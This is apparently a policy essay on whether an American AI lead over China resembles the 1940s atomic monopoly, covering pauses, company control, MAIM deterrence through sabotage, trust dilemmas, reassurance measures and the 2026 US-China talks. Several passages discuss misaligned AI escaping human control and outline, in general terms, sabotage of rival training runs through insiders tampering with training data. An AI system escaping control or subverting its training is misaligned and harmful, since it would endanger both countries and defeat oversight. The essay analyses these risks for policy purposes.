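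A useful technology is also hard to stop. If Truman had halted bomb production in 1946, few people outside Oak Ridge and Hanford would have noticed. A long halt in AI would cut the income of companies that have borrowed and built in expectation of growth, and would disappoint customers who rely on each new model. Pausing would therefore be harder than the length of the lead suggests.

### Companies hold the lead

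The American government owned the atomic bombs, the plants that made them and the secrets of their design. Truman could have offered Stalin a halt in production and then ordered one. A president who made the same offer about AI would have to bind several competing companies whose interests also differ from the government's.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of these companies with an American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A company head cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but can decide alone, without having been elected, to release a model that other people may later use to do great harm. Gibbons thinks the comparison is helpful here as a warning against giving individuals so much responsibility.

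The US government can keep an AI model off the market for at least a few weeks. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this and other interventions that summer as de facto licensing. But the episode does not show that the government could direct what the company builds next, share the company's research with a competitor, or keep a promise to Beijing for years. Truman had those powers over the atomic bomb, subject to Congress.

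Companies can also use the lead on their own initiative. Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. Six weeks is between a fifth and a third of a lead of four to seven months over China. But Anthropic's lead over its American competitors may be much shorter. In the July ranking of web code, Fable 5 was only 13 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company in that position can fall behind its American competitors long before the United States loses its lead over China.

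Private control of AI leaves the government fewer options, especially for bargaining. It spreads decisions among more people, so a single mistaken leader cannot close every option at once, but any one company can end a pause that the others want to keep.

### Danger to the holder

AI systems can act, whereas a stored American atomic bomb could not choose targets or try to escape. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, may harm the country that built it. Parrack wrote after a series of incidents with misaligned agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The worst fear is that people could lose control of a much more capable system altogether.

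This changes the value of waiting. In the invented example from the start, a deal signed now was worth 60, and waiting two years was worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. Now suppose that in each year of waiting there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader loses control of its own AI, with a loss of 200, and that signing now would remove the danger. The chance of getting through both years safely is 0.95², or about 90 per cent, and waiting is worth

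0.9025 × 80 − 0.0975 × 200 − 10 ≈ 43.

The government should sign. Even an annual risk of 1.8 per cent would be enough to make the two choices equal.

Using the lead for safety work could reduce this risk, but only if the leader slows down. A developer that stays ahead by having AI build more capable AI may increase the danger with every month of its lead. Safety work can also encourage developers to deploy immature systems sooner, as Stafford and colleagues found in a 2022 model of technology races that Hatz summarises. They also found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which is a point in favour of a larger lead.

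Linford reported that Anthropic had also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve their successors. That wait fits within the measured lead over China, though 90 days would use up most of a four-month lead. Whether it is long enough depends on how hard the safety problems are, which nobody knows.

The danger of losing control of an AI system may make it easier for the leader to reach an agreement. In 1946 American bombs threatened Moscow but not Washington, so the two governments had different reasons to worry about them. An AI system that escaped control could harm both China and the United States, whichever had built it. The follower would then have its own reason to want the leader to be careful, if it believed the warnings rather than dismissing them as a trick to hold it back.

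### Critics and defenders of the comparison

There are so many differences that some writers doubt the nuclear comparison is worth making. Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting American policy. She notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that a few months later the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That language suggests a single project that ends with a finished product, which describes the bomb of 1945 much better than it describes AI.

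Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to them. These are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that private companies develop it, that it is digital and hard to detect, that it changes quickly, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. The last objection is easy to underrate. Governments failed to agree on control of the atomic bomb even though Hiroshima had left no serious doubt about what it would do to a city, and no comparable event has settled the argument about AI.

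Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, because much of its usefulness does not depend on the two technologies being alike. It supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry and shows that governments once seriously discussed proposals as radical as international ownership of a whole industry. It also provides warnings, such as Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that secrecy can damage both a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs for cooperation. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in the review, conclude that a rival will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

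This defence is sound, but a warning from the 1940s applies to AI only if similar conditions hold. The United States held its monopoly for four years under one government and still could not make Stalin change his policy in Romania. A lead of several months, divided among companies, gives little reason to expect better results from pressure alone. The atomic case is much less informative about a lead that might be self-reinforcing, or about the wealth and scientific progress AI could bring, because the monopoly offered neither.

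## What a rival can do about an AI lead

In the 1940s the people who called for an early attack were on the leading side, because only the United States could bomb its rival's cities with atomic weapons. Today China, which is behind in AI, has hundreds of nuclear weapons and missiles that can reach any data centre in the United States. The commitment problem gives a state a reason to fight when it expects to be weaker later, and in an AI race that state may be China.

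### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the follower to turn to sabotage. They argue that a state seeking to dominate others with superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the system, and may have its rivals at its mercy if it keeps control. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait to find out. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

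A rival would probably start by spying on developers. At most companies, an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to do this. The rival could then use planted or blackmailed insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. The developer might not notice, because training results are hard to predict. More openly, the rival could disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at it, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving the data centre underground would help against missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long, and the site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

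For these reasons Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites would spot the site, and China would act before the United States was ready to dictate terms. They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could check that they had stopped. They want governments to make the threat of sabotage clear and limit the damage sabotage could do. Each government would explain in advance how it might escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. It would also accept inspections, so that rivals did not attack data centres that only served customers. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was complying.

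The threat works only if a rival recognises a bid for dominance in time. American intelligence could not find the main Soviet plants in the 1940s. Data centres are easier to find, but outsiders struggle to tell what a company is training in one. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up in the company's research.

Mistakes would therefore be common. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that a rival's spy agency flags 80 per cent of these but also 10 per cent of the harmless projects. It would flag 40 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If the rival attacked every flagged project, about 70 per cent of its attacks would hit harmless ones. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 80 per cent of the flagged projects would be real bids. These figures are invented, but they show why inspections matter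 so much to the scheme.

Sabotage could also escalate. A government whose power plant has just failed may not know whether the attacker wants to delay a training run or is preparing for war. Explaining the steps of escalation in advance makes this misunderstanding less likely, but it does not stop anyone from taking the next step. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that a non-nuclear attack may be more tempting because it seems less likely to bring all-out retaliation.

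A rival would often threaten sabotage after the leader had started its AI project. The threat would then be coercion rather than deterrence, and nuclear states have seldom coerced anyone successfully. But the rival may be able to carry out the sabotage without serious consequences for itself, which is one of the conditions under which Sechser and Fuhrmann expect coercion to work.

Developers could also spread their work over many sites. If a company keeps copies of its model at five sites, any of which could continue the research, an attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each one has a 59 per cent chance of disabling all five. With ten sites the chance is 35 per cent. The largest training runs are hard to split up, but Moonshot's success with very little computation suggests that smaller sites may be enough for useful work.

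The leader's own models could help it catch saboteurs and sabotage the follower in return. American models may not be as far ahead of Kimi K3 at attacking data centres as they are at exploiting browser flaws, which is a different task. If they are, the follower may be losing its ability to sabotage quietly just as its reason to do so grows. It would then have to act early, use cruder methods or give up. This makes MAIM look less stable than mutual assured destruction, which did not require either side to stop the other's research.

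China's nuclear weapons also give it less reason to strike. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. That might mean finding nearly every submarine and mobile missile launcher, and they note that several researchers doubt this will be possible. If Chinese leaders believe their weapons would survive, they can tolerate being behind. The danger is that they might lose that belief before anyone knows whether the advantage is real.

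### Why a race might defeat its purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts two assumptions should oppose a race to superintelligence. The assumptions, which they attribute to people who want the United States to race, are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They do not try to prove either assumption.

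If the assumptions are true, a rival might go to war to stop the project. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also endanger the country that built it if it escaped control, and competition would leave less time to prevent this. Even if the developers kept control, they would have so much power at home that democratic checks on them would probably fail.

In this argument, a country can avoid the risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what is at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. It might keep the project secret, but that is hardly possible for something so large. Or its rivals might believe that they can still win, but then the race is close and the leader may lose. This is a problem for anyone who wants a lead of one or two years, because a longer lead gives developers more time for safety work but also gives the follower less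 hope of catching up and more reason to interfere.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The table illustrates the difference with invented values for one country's outcomes.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

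In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it does better by holding back if its rival holds back too. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. The country should then hold back if

4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above two-thirds. Verification can raise *q*, and for this reason Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable.

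The argument depends on whether winning alone would be worse than mutual restraint. Someone who expects to keep control of the system, and does not expect China to attack, will value racing alone at 5, and inspectors by themselves will not change that. The argument is also weak against people who want only a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman treat that as a separate position, and it is close to Anthropic's idea of a contest without a finish line.

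Their confidence in verification looks less justified now than it did in 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026, companies use AI models to help build the models they will sell next, so inspectors might find no clear line between a commercial project and a dangerous one.

### How a leader could reassure its rival

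Patell and Guest consider how the United States could make a preventive attack less likely without giving up its lead. They discuss restraint, which they define as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if American AI made that easy. They think this would serve American interests because a war with China would do the United States severe harm even if it won.

A promise of restraint has to remain believable after the balance of power changes. A fine that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country enormously richer. American intentions might also change, because a new president could take office or power could change the current one. Patell and Guest test a long list of measures against these two problems.

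| Measure | How it would reassure China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges | Breaking them would damage the American reputation | A dominant country might not care |
| Spending money now to show good faith | Only a sincere government would seem willing to pay | An aggressive government would pay too, to avoid being attacked |
| Rules in AI models | Models would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users can get round the rules, and China could not rule out hidden models |
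| More power for Congress | A president could not easily attack alone | Congress might approve |
| Chips held abroad | The host country could seize them after an attack | The gains from attacking might be larger |
| Weapons that fire only in response to aggression | They could not start a war | Engineers would have to define aggression in terms a machine can detect |

The proposals on Congress would do the opposite of the law Forrestal wanted in 1947, which would have made it easier for a president to strike first. They would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 would have covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and end within hours. Patell and Guest also suggest closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert action, but they warn that new rules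 for AI-designed weapons could lead China to think such weapons were nearly ready.

The most interesting plan is to hold chips abroad, in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies would still be able to run their models on the chips remotely, but a valuable asset would be at risk. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a strategic balance based on a similar idea, with atomic plants spread among countries.

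Whether the arrangement works depends on whether the chips are worth more to the United States than an attack on China would gain it. If the chips are worth 100 and an attack would gain it 80, the United States can be expected to keep its promise. If AI raises the gain to 800, the same chips will not deter it. The United States could keep adding chips as its economy grew, but it would then be trusting a foreign government with a large part of its AI industry. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

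These measures would probably not solve the commitment problem if China were certain that the United States was about to become dominant. But real governments are uncertain, so a small amount of reassurance may be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then destroy their state. The overall risk is 12 per cent. If the destruction of their state counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from waiting is 12. A preventive attack that removed the risk for a certain loss of 10 would then be the better choice. If American measures reduce the 40 per cent chance to 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 9, and waiting becomes the better choice.

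The calculation also suggests that reassurance works best early. As the first two probabilities approach 100 per cent, the United States has to reduce the third much further to have the same effect. A government that establishes its dominance before offering guarantees will be offering them when China has the least reason to believe them.

### Does a larger lead bring better terms?

A larger American lead may make China keener to have a deal, but it also makes an American promise harder to trust. Anthropic's claim that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large covers only the first effect. As an invented example, suppose that with a six-month lead there is a 40 per cent chance that China wants a deal and an 80 per cent chance that it trusts the United States to keep one. At twelve months both figures are 60 per cent, and at twenty-four months they are 80 and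 30 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives overall chances of 32, 36 and 24 per cent, so the longest lead gives the worst odds.

The Baruch Plan failed while the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. This counts against the idea that a larger lead always helps, but it does not show that a smaller lead would have done better, because Stalin had several other reasons to refuse. Anthropic could also reply that it wants the United States and China to talk about dangers they share, which should require less trust than asking China to disarm.

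Others would give up the lead in exchange for safety. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train AI models and ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI. The draft assumes that the parties will not trust one another, so it relies on tracking AI chips and checking what their owners do with them.

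A limit on training would be easier to schedule than Baruch's plan, because both countries could stop at the same time. Neither would have to open its territory years before the other gave anything up. The United States could no longer extend its lead in models, but it would still own far more chips and could run far more copies of the models still legal.

An inventory of chips has the same drawback as the uranium survey of 1946, because it would show a rival which data centres to sabotage. The danger is smaller now, since large data centres are hard to hide and both countries could retaliate. The two governments could reduce it further by exchanging their lists in small, matched batches. The ban on research would be much harder to check. Patell and Guest note that even to check a simple promise about what AI models can do, a rival would have to confirm that the known models complied and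 that no other powerful models existed.

### What governments did in 2026

The agreements Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 were far more modest. On 20 September China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade talks in New York, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in a single sentence. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, officials talked about sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

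President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and at the end of the visit the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The American text refers to "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither passage defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

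Such a hotline could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, or a data centre suddenly failed, officials could ask what had happened before assuming the worst. That would address the danger of escalation in MAIM without requiring either side to reveal its research. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

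At the end of September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Legal force would make American promises to China more credible, but it would not reassure Beijing much unless Chinese officials could check the audits.

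Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

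The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be allowed to launch major military action by itself. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so for now the evidence for one is Bessent's description of the conversation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

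These talks give little support to the idea that a lead brings better terms. The published commitments on AI applied equally to both countries, and a shared fear of accidents would explain them without any American leverage. In Shenzhen, Xi, whose country is behind, asked for more coordination, while Trump resisted regulation. The side that is ahead may see less need for an agreement, as Baruch did in 1946.

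The new chip restrictions did not stop the Shenzhen meeting either, so pressure and talks can coexist, at least while the talks require so little of either country. A harder test would be an agreement that required either country to admit inspectors or delay a model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their main unfinished business is tariffs, not AI.
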